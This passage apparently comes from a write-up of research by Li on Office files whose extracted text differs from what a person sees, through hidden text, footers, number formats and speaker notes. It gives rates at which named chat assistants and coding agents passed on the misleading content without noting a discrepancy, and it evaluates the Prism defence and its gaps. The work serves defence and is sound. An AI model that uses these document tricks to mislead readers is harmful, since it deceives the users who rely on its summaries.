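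A detector can't simply reject documents with these features. In a sample of 2,229 real files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 56% of Word documents had footers. In 7% of spreadsheets, the number format changed the displayed value substantially.

Li built five misleading documents and gave each one ten times to four chat assistants and four coding agents, which can choose their own tools for reading a file. The table shows how often each system gave the misleading answer without mentioning a discrepancy.

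| Developer | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini: 100% | Antigravity: 22% |
| Anthropic | Claude: 80% | Claude Code: 24% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT: 40% | Codex: 82% |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Microsoft 365 Copilot: 80% | Copilot CLI: 86% |

The difference within a single company's products suggests that how a file reaches the model matters more than which model reads it. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the documents and inspected their parts, while Codex and Copilot CLI relied on standard extraction. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the assistants had to summarise each file and the agents received more specific tasks. Li provides stronger evidence from a controlled test, which gave three models the extracted text of four of the documents. Every answer was wrong, but all were right when the text came from corrected versions.

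The percentages measure how these systems handle five files, and repeating a trial ten times doesn't replace testing more documents. A vendor can also change the result by switching to another extractor.

### Rebuilding the visible document with Prism

Li's defence, Prism, gives the model the text that a person would see. It changes only the model's copy of the file, unlike content disarm and reconstruction, which replaces the file that the user opens. Prism can also run beside an existing extractor and report where their outputs differ.

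Prism has two parts. The first is an interpreter that applies the display rules in the Office file specification. It leaves out hidden text, includes footers that appear on the page and converts stored numbers to their displayed form. The second part handles cases the specification doesn't settle, such as the reading order on a slide. It draws the page with two separate programs, has a vision model transcribe each version and reports the passage as ambiguous if the transcriptions differ.

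Prism recovered the visible content of all five misleading documents. The interpreter also handled all 28 further documents that Li generated. Three models gave misleading answers all 84 times with ordinary extraction and never with Prism. But Li made these documents with kinds of manipulation that the interpreter already covers, so the results mainly show that it applies its rules correctly.

The interpreter takes about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown, a popular extractor. Drawing and transcribing the pages takes about 12 seconds. About 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents contain text that may need this slower step, which would add an average of up to 0.5 seconds per spreadsheet and 2.5 seconds per Word document. Nearly all presentations need it. A chat assistant could probably tolerate the delay, but a company that indexes millions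 of slides might not.

Presentations are also where the defence is least complete. Ten of the 19 places where extractors read invisible text are in PowerPoint files, which the interpreter doesn't yet cover. Li tested the slower step on 26 slide layouts, mainly for reading order. It was correct on all 14 layouts with one clear order. The other 12 had no single right answer to compare with, and the two drawing programs disagreed on only one of them.

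An attacker can also use text that is displayed but too small to read. The interpreter keeps such text because no display rule hides it. Transcribing an image of the page might leave it out, but Li has not tested this. As with photos, the specification doesn't determine what a person will notice.

When Prism ran beside an extractor on 193 harmless documents, it flagged five, or 2.6%. Several of the five contained real disagreements, such as text outside the visible slide, so a warning may be more appropriate than blocking the file. If Prism replaces the extractor, the model receives only the visible slides, so it can't include speaker notes that a user may want in a summary.
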